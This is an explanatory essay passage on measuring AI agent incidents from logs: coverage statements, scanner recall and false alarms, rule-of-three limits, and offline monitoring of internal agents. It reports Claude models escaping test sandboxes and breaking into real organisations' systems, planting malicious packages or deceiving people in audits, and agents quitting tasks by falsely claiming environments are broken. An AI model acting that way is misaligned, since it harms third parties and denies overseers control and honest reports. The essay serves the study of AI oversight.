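A log can satisfy these articles and still leave out most of what an investigator would want. The web shop's coding agent is probably not a high-risk system, so the articles would not require a log of it. A company with hiring software might comply by recording each applicant's file number, score and time of assessment. The three articles do not expressly require it to keep the model's written reasoning. If an applicant complains in the eighth month, the company may already have deleted the log. The phrase "under their control" also allows gaps, because a provider and a deployer may each assume that the other has the records.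 Neither has to publish the share of sessions with missing logs.

General-purpose models come under separate rules. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice must send a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, by the time a model reaches the market. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the report must include five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. Random selection stops a developer from choosing five flattering samples, but a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs will appear in a set of five only about 4.9% of the time (1 − 0.99^5). TNW also points out that inputs and outputs are what remain when a model's reasoning is no longer written as text.

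### Privacy, cost and coverage statements

Recording everything and keeping it forever is risky because agents' logs contain a lot of personal information. The shop's transcripts contain customers' names, addresses and purchases, and an agent that handles a company's email will copy its staff's correspondence into the log. A complete archive would attract thieves, and employers may be tempted to use it to watch their staff. The possibility of helping some future investigation is a weak reason to keep a patient's medical history indefinitely. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary.

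The operator can often keep what an investigation needs without keeping private details. The redaction software could replace each customer's name with the same code throughout, so an investigator could still tell that two commands concerned the same person. It could replace the date of an order with its age, which would preserve the evidence that `orders` was live. When the contents expire, the operator can keep the number of sessions and the types of action in each. None of this fully replaces the original text, and combinations of small details can sometimes still identify a person.

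Cost is not a good reason to discard text. At about one megabyte per transcript, roughly the length of a novel, 100,000 transcripts take up 100 gigabytes, which costs a few dollars a month to store at typical cloud prices. Copies of the machines that the agents worked on make it much easier to rerun an agent from the moment before an incident, but they are far larger. At ten gigabytes per session, copies for the same 100,000 sessions would fill a million gigabytes and cost something like $20,000 a month, so it makes more sense to save them for a random sample and for the sessions with the most dangerous permissions. Having AI models read everything is also expensive. TNW mentions a 20% compute overhead for OpenAI's monitoring of its own systems.

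Since some records will always be missing, anyone who publishes a rate or an all-clear should publish a *coverage statement* with it, a short account of what the logs leave out. For the operator with 100,000 sessions, it might read:

Our billing system counted 100,000 sessions in June. We have complete transcripts of 90,000. Another 6,000 came from customers with zero-retention contracts, 3,000 crashed before the log was saved, and we cannot explain the loss of the last 1,000. The transcripts contain summaries of the model's reasoning, not the full text. We have no records of what happened on other companies' servers.

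The total has to come from billing or another independent system, because logging software that fails to record a session will usually fail to count it too. The breakdown lets readers apply their own assumptions. A reader might accept that the zero-retention customers had at most ten times the logged rate of harm, which allows for 60 harmful sessions, but assume nothing about the other 4,000. That reader's upper bound is (90 + 60 + 4,000) / 100,000, or 4.15%. The operator could lower it substantially by finding out what happened in the 3,000 crashed sessions.

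Reasoning needs its own entry in the statement, because a logged chain of thought reveals less about a model that can do a lot without one. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides monitoring into five sequential conditions, ending with the monitor catching the harm, and proposes an indicator for each. If several indicators fail, the earliest shows where monitoring first broke down. Some developers already disclose part of this voluntarily. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessor, and OpenAI has reported a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Customers who read these disclosures know to put less weight on a transcript in which the model never mentions doing anything wrong.

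## How much a search of the logs finds

Even a complete log is useful only if a search finds the harmful runs in it. Suppose the web shop has a transcript of every session last month, and its scanner finds one deleted database. The result would look the same if there had been five deletions and the scanner had missed four. The shop therefore has to measure the scanner's recall some other way, which is difficult for rare incidents.

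### Building and checking a scanner

Dubois and colleagues divide log analysis into seven steps. Analysts decide on a purpose, collect the logs in a database, read some of them, turn the purpose into a precise question, build a scanner, check it against human labels, and only then use its results. The example they use throughout is a set of runs on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges, in which the agents scored lower than expected.

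In the low-scoring runs, the researchers saw agents decline important steps as "too dangerous" or stop halfway. They first tried to count these cases with a keyword search, which missed refusals that used other words. A longer list of keywords would probably not have helped for long, because the wording of refusals varies between generations of models.

They replaced the keywords with an AI model that gives each transcript one of four labels: the agent earnestly tries the task, objects but then makes real progress, avoids the task without saying so, or refuses persistently and never starts. The model reads the whole transcript because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

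AI scanners make mistakes that a keyword search cannot. In early trials, this one sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of labelling the transcript, so the researchers rewrote its instructions. Scanners also report content that is not in the transcript, so Dubois and colleagues recommend making them cite the relevant passage. With long transcripts, scanners tend to overlook things in the middle. Splitting the transcript into pieces helps, but a piece can lack the context that makes an action harmful. For example, the shop's deletion of `orders` looks like routine cleaning if the piece omits the lookup that returned an order from that morning.

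To check the scanner, a researcher labelled transcripts by hand, and the team compared the two sets of labels on 400 samples. On the plain question of whether the agent had refused, the scanner achieved an *F1 score* of 0.998. This score combines recall with *precision*, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 0.998 means about one error for every 250 refusals correctly found. That is excellent agreement with the human labels, but a person and a scanner working from the same definition can agree perfectly even if the definition leaves out some kinds of refusal. When reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some models had given up, claiming that the task was unsolvable or the test environment was broken. They widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this and ran the scanner again.

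It is also unclear which scanner got the score, because the paper names GPT-5 as the model under test in one sentence and gives the result for Claude Sonnet 4 in the next. This matters because the researchers recommend validating the whole setup again whenever the model behind it changes.

### Anthropic's three searches

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own hacking evaluations for something similar, and identified three incidents the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude had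 broken into the real systems of three organisations. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

The search was worth doing. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs, a figure that is easy to mistake for the number of runs that may have had internet access.

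In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access. A scan of these runs revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, explains that the July scan had relied on an "agentic search" by AI agents. Anthropic says it used this method because of the number of transcripts and because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

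The July search had therefore found three of at least four incidents, a recall of at most 75%. Nobody could have calculated that from the July report. The report also dated the earliest incidents to April, about three months too late.

SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes the missed transcripts as a separate batch. If so, the January run was not among the 141,006 runs, and reading those more carefully would not have helped. An independent count of the runs, as in a coverage statement, would have helped. That count could come, for example, from the system that schedules the evaluations.

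Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, as well as training runs, the logs of agents started by other agents, and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A filter looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and, Anthropic reports, no other cases of similar or worse severity.

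The wording does not rule out lesser incidents. The four also exclude an incident that UK AISI reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to assess that incident separately. The filter could flag an incident only if the transcript contained the signs it looked for. An agent that reached an outside system through a relay with an internal-looking address might leave none of those signs.

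The wide search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the July one, but many of the extra transcripts came from tasks in which an agent had little reason to attack anything, so the amount of evidence did not grow in proportion. They were worth including because Anthropic's earlier guess about where to look had been wrong, but recall cannot be inferred from their number.

### What finding four out of four supports

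When a search has several stages, an incident has to survive all of them. Suppose an archive contains 100 incidents, a filter passes on 90 of them, and an AI reviewer recognises 80% of those 90. The search finds 72, so its recall is

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

The reviewer's 80% recall must be measured on incidents that passed the filter, because these may be easier or harder to recognize than the rest. The search can find at most the 90 incidents that the filter passed on, however good the reviewer is. If the archive held only 95% of all incidents, perhaps because someone overlooked a batch of transcripts, overall recall would fall to about 68%. Five stages with 90% recall each would together find 59% of incidents.

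By contrast, running two scanners side by side can find more incidents than running either alone, if a flag from either is enough. If one misses 10% of incidents, the other misses 20%, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Dubois and colleagues recommend running different methods in parallel because they may catch different patterns. If the same misleading sentence can fool two AI reviewers, they will miss many of the same incidents, so adding a second copy of the same scanner helps much less.

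Anthropic's wide search had at least one test of its recall, which was that it found all four known incidents. This sounds like 100%. But if the true recall is r, and each incident is an independent trial, the probability of finding all four is r⁴. Setting this equal to 5% gives

r = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

A search that finds only 47% of incidents would still find four out of four about one time in 20. In the usual language of statistics, four out of four is compatible at 95% confidence with a recall as low as 47%. The same calculation shows how many known incidents a search would have to find, without a single miss, to support a stronger claim:

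| Known incidents, all found | Lowest recall compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Even 47% is generous. One of the four incidents consisted of four separate runs that attacked the same company, and a search needed to catch only one of them to find the incident. If r now stands for the recall on a single run, the probability of finding all four incidents is

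r³ × (1 − (1 − r)⁴)

which equals 5% when r is about 39%. The incidents were also alike. All four happened in evaluations built by the same partner, a company called Irregular, and in all four Claude had internet access that it was not supposed to have. A search that is good at finding this kind of incident could be much worse at finding others.

A more serious problem is that Anthropic designed the wide search after it had found all four incidents. If the designers adjusted the search until it caught those four, it was certain to find them, whether its recall on unfamiliar incidents was 95% or 20%. Finding them again would then have a likelihood ratio of 1 and would not favor either figure. In a fairer test, designers who had not seen one of the incidents would build the search from the other three, then check whether it found the fourth. They could repeat this with each incident left out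 in turn, but because the incidents are similar, the results would still overstate the search's recall on unfamiliar ones.

The wide search is still good evidence that Anthropic's archive does not contain dozens more incidents like the known ones, but it is weak evidence that the archive does not contain one or two. At a recall of 47%, the search would miss a single further incident more often than not. If there were ten, its chance of missing all of them would be less than one in 500.

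### Why most flags are false

An operator could raise recall by making the scanner flag anything remotely suspicious, but false alarms limit this approach. When the behaviour is rare, even an accurate scanner produces a huge number of them.

Take an archive of one million transcripts, ten of which contain an incident. The scanner has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags nine of the ten incidents and about 10,000 of the harmless transcripts, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. With π for the base rate, s for recall and f for the false positive rate, the general formula is

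precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the same answer. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, which raises the odds from 1:99,999 to only about 1:1,111.

Analysts can easily miss this low precision when they test a scanner on a validation set. They usually include many more examples of the behaviour than the archive contains, because they could not measure recall otherwise. With 200 harmful and 200 harmless transcripts, the same scanner would flag 180 of the harmful ones and two of the harmless ones, giving a precision of 99% and an F1 score of 0.94. On the archive of one million, its precision is 0.09% and its F1 score about 0.002. If the transcripts are of similar kinds, recall and the false positive rate carry over from the validation set to the archive, but precision and F1 do not, because they also depend on how common the behaviour is.

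Large searches therefore need a second stage. If an AI reviewer with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% reads the 10,009 flagged transcripts, about 107 remain, of which seven are real incidents. People can read 107 transcripts in a few days. However, the reviewer also discards about two of the nine incidents that the scanner found. Its false positive rate will probably also be higher than 1%, because the harmless transcripts that reach it are the ones that look most like incidents.

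Anthropic's filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, of which at most seven belong to the four known incidents. If the Claude review had wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand, people would have had to read about 9,200 false alarms. Anyone who runs a search on this scale therefore has a strong reason to make the reviewer flag transcripts less readily, which usually makes it miss more real incidents.

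### Estimating a true rate from flags

For more common behaviour, such as refusals, an analyst may want a rate and not a list of cases. The share of transcripts that a scanner flags is a poor estimate because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. If a scanner flags a share p of all transcripts, then

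p = πs + (1 − π)f

and solving for the true rate gives

π = (p − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a scanner with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 300 of 10,000 transcripts. The true rate is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 2.53%, which is 253 transcripts. The scanner would catch about 202 of those and wrongly flag about 98 others.

The correction is only as accurate as the two error rates it uses. If the analyst ran the scanner on 1,000 harmless transcripts and it flagged ten, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. As it rises across that range, the estimated rate of the behaviour falls from 3.1% to 1.5%, before allowing for uncertainty about recall.

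This method is unreliable for rare behaviour because a small error in the false positive rate can change the result too much. If the scanner had flagged 1.05% of transcripts, the corrected rate would be 0.06% with a false positive rate of 1.0%, but below zero with a rate of 1.1%. In such cases, it is better to have people check every flag and divide the number of confirmed incidents by the recall. For example, nine confirmed incidents and a recall of 90% suggest ten incidents in total.

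The formula also shows when an analyst can do without exact error rates. If the scanner makes the same kinds of mistakes on two groups of transcripts, the difference between the shares it flags is

p₁ − p₂ = (π₁ − π₂)(s − f)

As long as the scanner is better than chance, the group with more flags also has the higher true rate, apart from random variation. Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders in its study of the incidents and could not check all their outputs by hand. It is most confident in results that compare the graders' output across conditions, and it advises more caution about absolute rates from a single grader. However, these comparisons fail if the grader's accuracy differs between the groups. For example, a model that phrases its refusals more plainly than another might appear to refuse more often.

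### Planted cases, audits and held-out labels

All these calculations need a value for recall. When real incidents are scarce, evaluators usually estimate it by adding transcripts of known misbehaviour to the logs as test cases and counting how many the search finds.

The test cases have to look real. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used 500 artificial transcripts made with a method called STRIDE. One AI model writes a transcript in which an agent does something plainly harmful, such as stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. A different model judges whether the transcript looks realistic, and the process repeats until it passes. The revisions add the small errors and recoveries of an ordinary run. STRIDE also records where the evidence of misbehaviour appears in each transcript, so an analyst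 could check whether a scanner flagged the transcript for the right reason.

If an operator plants 50 such cases and the search finds 45, the estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78% to 97%. It helps to break this figure down by whether the agent explains itself. For example, the search might find all 25 cases in which the agent states its intention but only 20 of the 25 in which it gives no explanation, so the estimated recall for the second group would be only 80%.

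Planted cases measure recall only for the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought of planting. An AI model judged the realism of the STRIDE transcripts, so they may contain oddities that a person would notice, or that another AI model would detect without understanding the harm. The result also depends on where the operator plants the cases. If Anthropic had added test cases to its 141,006 runs in July, the search might have found every one and still missed the January incident, which was in a different batch. To test the whole search, an operator would have to plant cases where the evaluations originally save their logs.

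A random audit of unflagged records can find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought of. Take 10,000 transcripts, of which the scanner flags 300. People read those and confirm 200. They also read 485 of the other 9,700, chosen at random, and find three more cases. Each audited transcript stands for 20, so the scanner probably missed about 60 cases, and its recall is

200 / (200 + 60) ≈ 77%

This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only three cases. The search could reasonably have missed anywhere from 12 to about 175 cases, which puts recall between 94% and 53%. Even so, the audit would show that there were more than the 200 confirmed cases.

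Random audits are unlikely to find very rare incidents. In the archive of one million transcripts, the scanner missed one incident among roughly 990,000 unflagged transcripts. An auditor who reads 1,000 of those at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. For a single missed incident among the 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's filter did not flag, the chance would be about one in 470,000. The auditor can do somewhat better by sampling more heavily from unflagged transcripts in which harm was most feasible, such as hacking evaluations, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Planted cases are still a more practical way to measure recall for such incidents.

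Both methods rely on people to decide what counts as a case. Dubois and colleagues advise that the people who label transcripts should not see the scanner's output or know what result the researcher hopes for. For a judgement such as whether an action was reckless, several people should label each transcript, and the analyst should report how often they disagreed. If two careful readers agree on only 80% of transcripts, a scanner that agrees with one of them 95% of the time probably reproduces that reader's habits.

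The labels that give the final recall figure should also come from held-out logs, transcripts that nobody used to build or adjust the scanner. In their own example, Dubois and colleagues looked at the validation results, changed the definition of an indirect refusal, and compared the scanner with the same validation set again, so that set was no longer fully held out. This does little harm in a worked example, but for a safety claim the analyst should set aside another batch of labelled transcripts and use it only once, after the last change.

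### What developers' monitoring figures leave out

Some developers continually search their own staff's use of AI agents. In *offline monitoring*, an AI model reviews what the agents have already done and flags suspicious transcripts, and people examine what remains after any further filtering. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, published by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, examined the performance figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, the only companies it found that had published any. It concludes that outsiders can't tell from these figures how effective either company's monitoring is.

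OpenAI's figures cover five months and tens of millions of coding sessions. According to IT Brief UK, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none triggered an alert at the highest level. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others they had not.

This last result has the same weakness as finding four out of four. GovAI objects that the result means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 20 obvious and 80 subtle. Employees report the 20 obvious ones, and the monitor catches those and ten of the subtle ones. It has flagged everything employees reported and found extra cases, but its recall is 30%. The highest alert level is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming, which employees would be especially unlikely to notice,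 so their reports are a particularly poor test of that level.

Anthropic tests its monitor with planted attacks and publishes how often the monitor flags them. GovAI objects that a later filter can discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it, and that Anthropic does not report how many planted attacks reach a human reviewer. If the monitor flagged 90% of them and the filter discarded half of those, people would see 45%. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's risk report, says that about 50 transcripts a week reach human reviewers. Reviewers can manage that many, but we can't tell from that figure how many incidents the filter removed.

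GovAI asks companies to publish three percentages that an outsider could multiply together. They are the share of AI activity that the company monitors, the share of planted attacks that reach a human reviewer, and the share of those that the reviewer escalates. With invented values of 90%, 70% and 90%, the result is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.57

so about 57% of attacks would lead to some response. The calculation assumes that attacks are no more common in the unmonitored activity. GovAI therefore asks for the share monitored in each type of deployment, since an average of 90% could conceal a small but risky group of agents with no monitoring at all.

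The planted attacks also have to resemble real ones, or the percentages mean little. In a small test, Anthropic ran part of its offline monitoring on transcripts from the first three incidents and concluded that the monitor would have flagged two and probably missed the third. Two out of three is compatible with a recall anywhere from 9% to 99%, but a miss on a real incident is still a good reason to distrust a high score on planted attacks. Because an agent's written reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer, the planted attacks should include some in which that reasoning makes a harmful action sound permitted.

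There are reasons to keep some of this private. Anthropic's monitoring did not reach all use of agents inside the company, and there were simple ways to switch it off. The blog post reports that Anthropic left the details out of the public version of its risk report to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models. That is a good reason to withhold instructions for avoiding the monitor, but a much weaker one for withholding the share of planted attacks that reach a person, because that number wouldn't help an agent avoid the monitor. Coverage figures are a harder case because they could show where monitoring is thin, though a company can also close the gap. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

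Finally, GovAI asks for the time between an attack and its detection. Offline monitoring detects an action only after it has happened, but early detection can limit further harm, for example by giving a victim time to change stolen passwords. Anthropic's July search came about three months after the earliest incident it found. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

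## What a record without incidents shows

Suppose the web shop searches 3,000 sessions for deleted databases and finds none. The record would probably look the same if the agent deleted a live database in one session out of 10,000. A clean record can therefore show how high the rate could plausibly be, but not that it is zero.

### The rule of three

If every run has the same probability p of an incident, and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without an incident is (1 − p)^n. To find a 95% upper limit on p, set this probability to 5%:

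(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Any higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in 20. The shop's limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this *rule of three* to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell its main example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. A dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new dye has such a reaction. The upper limit on the new dye's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is about twelve times the risk of the old dye.

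The chance that 167 patients in a row have no reaction is 78% if the new dye is as risky as the old one and 97.5% if it is ten times safer. The likelihood ratio is only 1.25, so the clean record barely helps a doctor choose between the two dyes.

Surgeons have the same difficulty. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule when some were claiming zero deaths in their series of operations, and recommended it for more than 30 cases. For ten cases without an adverse event, the rule gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

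The limit is an upper bound, and using it as an estimate can be incautious. Winkler and colleagues describe a screening test for a rare genetic disorder that had given about 13,000 correct negatives before one author's newborn daughter tested positive. Her chance of having the disorder was about 2% if the false positive rate was taken to be 3/13,000, but about 5% with their best estimate of that rate. An analyst whose scanner has never raised a false alarm could make the same mistake and dismiss its first flag too easily.

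### Missed incidents and related runs

The rule assumes that the search would have found any incident. If the search has recall r, a run produces a *detected* incident with probability p × r, and the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × r)

At a recall of 50%, the shop's limit doubles to 0.2%. Sessions without logs don't count towards n at all.

Recall is usually an estimate, so a careful operator may put the lowest plausible recall into the formula. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such conservative limits compounds their pessimism. The extra pessimism may be acceptable in an upper limit on one model's risk, but it can distort a comparison between two models if the operator makes more pessimistic assumptions about one than the other.

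Related runs usually need a much bigger correction. Say an operator has 100,000 sessions without an incident, 200 for each of 500 types of task. The simple rule gives a limit of 0.003%. But if an agent is dangerous only in certain types of task, the 200 sessions of each type are partly repeats of the same test.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. If m is the number of sessions per type and ρ is the correlation between two sessions of the same type, then

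design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the correlation ρ is 0, the outcome of one session doesn't help predict the outcome of the next one of its type. If ρ is 1, sessions of the same type always have the same outcome. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 100,000 sessions are equivalent to only about 4,800 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.003% to about 0.06%.

The 0.06% can be derived from a simple case in which the agent deletes databases in 10% of sessions of a few bad task types and never in the others, which produces a correlation of about 0.1. Two hundred sessions of a bad type would almost certainly include a deletion, so the clean record shows that none of the 500 types was bad. By the rule of three, at most 3/500, or 0.6%, of the task types from which the 500 were drawn are bad. Since the agent deletes a database in 10% of sessions of a bad type, the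 deletion rate across all sessions is at most 0.06%.

The correction is rough. If the rates of the task types follow a beta distribution, a common statistical model for proportions, the same correlation gives a limit of about 0.02%, which is still seven times the simple figure.

Repeating the same tasks hardly helps. Doubling the data to 400 sessions of each type would give the operator the equivalent of only about 4,900 independent sessions. Spreading the original 100,000 sessions over 1,000 task types would be equivalent to about 9,200 independent sessions and would cut the limit to 0.03%.

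An operator can't estimate how strongly incidents are correlated across runs from a record that contains none. The operator has to use the correlation for a milder and more common behaviour instead, such as attempted database deletions that the permission system blocked. The known incidents suggest that incidents do cluster. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs of one evaluation. Runs can also influence each other directly, as some did in a UK test, and a correction for similar tasks may not account for that.

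### Driverless cars and aircraft software

Other engineers faced this problem long before AI agents did, because the failures they most want to rule out are also rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Without a single death, the cars would need

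3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years in the best case. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years and involve about 96 deaths.

Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then without killing anyone. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers. Injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles for human drivers, so about four million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars cause injuries no more often. Similarly, an AI agent developer's clean records can support a claim about common, minor harms long before they can support one about catastrophes.

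*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers even stricter requirements, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight (about 114,000 years). Such a requirement can make sense because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

They also worked out what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, and who has seen t₀ hours without a failure,

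P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An incident rate too low to show up in testing can still produce many incidents in use. If a system has run for 1,000 hours without an incident, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is 50%. The same formula, past use divided by the sum of past and future use, works approximately for runs of an agent. If a model completes 10,000 test runs without an incident and customers then run it 10 million times under the same conditions, the chance of no incident is 10,000 / 10,010,000, or about 0.1%.

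The limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and the evidence available, according to *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). The paper rejects the common reading of earlier work as proof of a fixed numerical limit. Fast computers have made very long simulated tests practical. But once the number of tests is large enough, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test software and the method of judging results can be trusted.

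Evaluators of AI agents have reached that point, since they can run hundreds of thousands of tests. More runs would not have corrected the setup error in Anthropic's hacking evaluations, where Claude had internet access but was told in its instructions that it didn't.

### When earlier knowledge lowers the burden

A December 2025 post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, objects to Kalra and Paddock's approach because nobody builds a car and puts it on the road knowing nothing about how it will behave. It argues that the realistic question is how much the miles driven add to the confidence the developers could justify beforehand.

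The objection can change the upper limit a lot. In the dye example, suppose doctors expect the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, and are 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%, five times the old dye's. When Winkler and colleagues represent this belief as a probability distribution and update it with the 167 clean cases, the upper limit drops from 1.8% to 0.11%.

However, the answer depends on the starting belief. If the doctors keep the same average risk but change how firmly they hold that belief, the limit can be as high as 0.4%. Even if they start with no information, they still have to choose a starting belief, because statisticians have several standard ways of representing ignorance, and these give quite different limits when there are no incidents.

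One simple version, which Winkler and colleagues take from other statisticians, treats the earlier evidence as b extra clean runs:

p ≈ 3/(n + b)

Suppose a new model has 10,000 clean sessions and its predecessor had 90,000. If the old sessions count in full, the limit is 0.003%. If each counts for a tenth of a new session, it is 0.016%, and if they don't count, it is 0.03%. How much they should count depends on how closely the new model resembles the old one. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity for software, and a retrained AI model is probably harder to compare with its predecessor than most programs are.

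A developer's good track record is weaker evidence that its next model will be safe than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded in all n attempts, and we knew nothing beforehand about its reliability, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models in a row, there would still be a one in 12 chance that the next one is unsafe.

Knowing the design is much more useful when it rules an event out. If the shop removes the agent's permission to delete databases, it no longer needs thousands of clean sessions to argue that the agent won't delete one. It needs to check that the permission is off and that the agent can't delete the data another way, such as by deleting the underlying files.

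Prior knowledge about a system can replace a long record without incidents only if somebody has verified it on the system actually in use. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. The design argument was sound, but it depended on isolation that was not in place. Prior knowledge must also come from a source other than the log in question, or the analyst will count the same evidence twice.

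### Why a limit expires

A limit on the failure rate inferred from a record without incidents applies only to the system and conditions that produced the record. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to convert a test result from one environment to another. Even a repair can invalidate a record, because it may introduce a new fault.

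Almost everything about an AI agent and its use can change. A new version of the model may behave differently on the same task. A new tool, such as one that can access the shop's backups, makes new kinds of damage possible. Users find new jobs for the agent, and some users are hostile.

Reviewers sometimes state when their conclusions stop applying. *METR's Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models and explicitly excludes Claude Mythos Preview. Developers now release models so often that a record may still be short when the model it covers is out of date.

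If only the mix of tasks changes, and the analyst knows how, it is possible to adjust the limit. Take 100,000 independent sessions without an incident, of which 1% involved live customer data. Later, half of all sessions involve live data. In the worst case, all the risk is in those sessions. The record contains 1,000 of them, so the limit for them is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. They make up half of the new use, so the overall limit is 0.15%, which is 50 times the original 0.003%. In general:

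new limit = 3/n × the largest ratio of any category's share in use to its share in the record

If the record contains no sessions of some category, the ratio is infinite and the record sets no limit at all.

### What Anthropic's audits had never tested

Anthropic's pre-release audits had a gap of this kind. Anthropic states that the audits did not warn it of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. More audits of the same kind might well have missed this misalignment too.

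After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated versions of the missing situation. In one, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, but could get it only by going outside the scope of the exercise. An AI auditor simulated the environment, including a realistic internet. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like plant a malicious software package, fake an identity, deceive a person or break into a third party's system. In a second set of scenarios, a model could not finish ordinary technical work without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

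| Model | Severely harmful action in the flag exercise | Attempt to escape the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

Anthropic ran the flag exercise 150 times. The rate fell from 82% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which is far too large a drop to be due to chance. The difference between the two newer models could easily be due to chance.

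These results are good evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually willing to do harm in the flag exercise. They are much weaker evidence that the newer models are safe, because Opus 4.7 scored lower in that exercise than either of those models, yet it attacked a real company. The models' ranking also changes with the scenario. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than its other production models across all the replications, but in Anthropic's own figures Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate of sandbox escapes.

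Anthropic is cautious about generalising, for several reasons. The auditor actively tries to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. The order of the models may depend on details of how the auditor works. And nobody knows how often an agent in ordinary use meets an impossible task with unclear permissions. The rate in use is

P(such a situation) × P(harmful action in such a situation)

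and the simulation measures only the second factor, and that imperfectly. If the second factor were 31% in real use and such situations arose in one session out of 1,000, there would be about 310 harmful sessions per million. If they arose in one out of a million, there would be about one in every three million.

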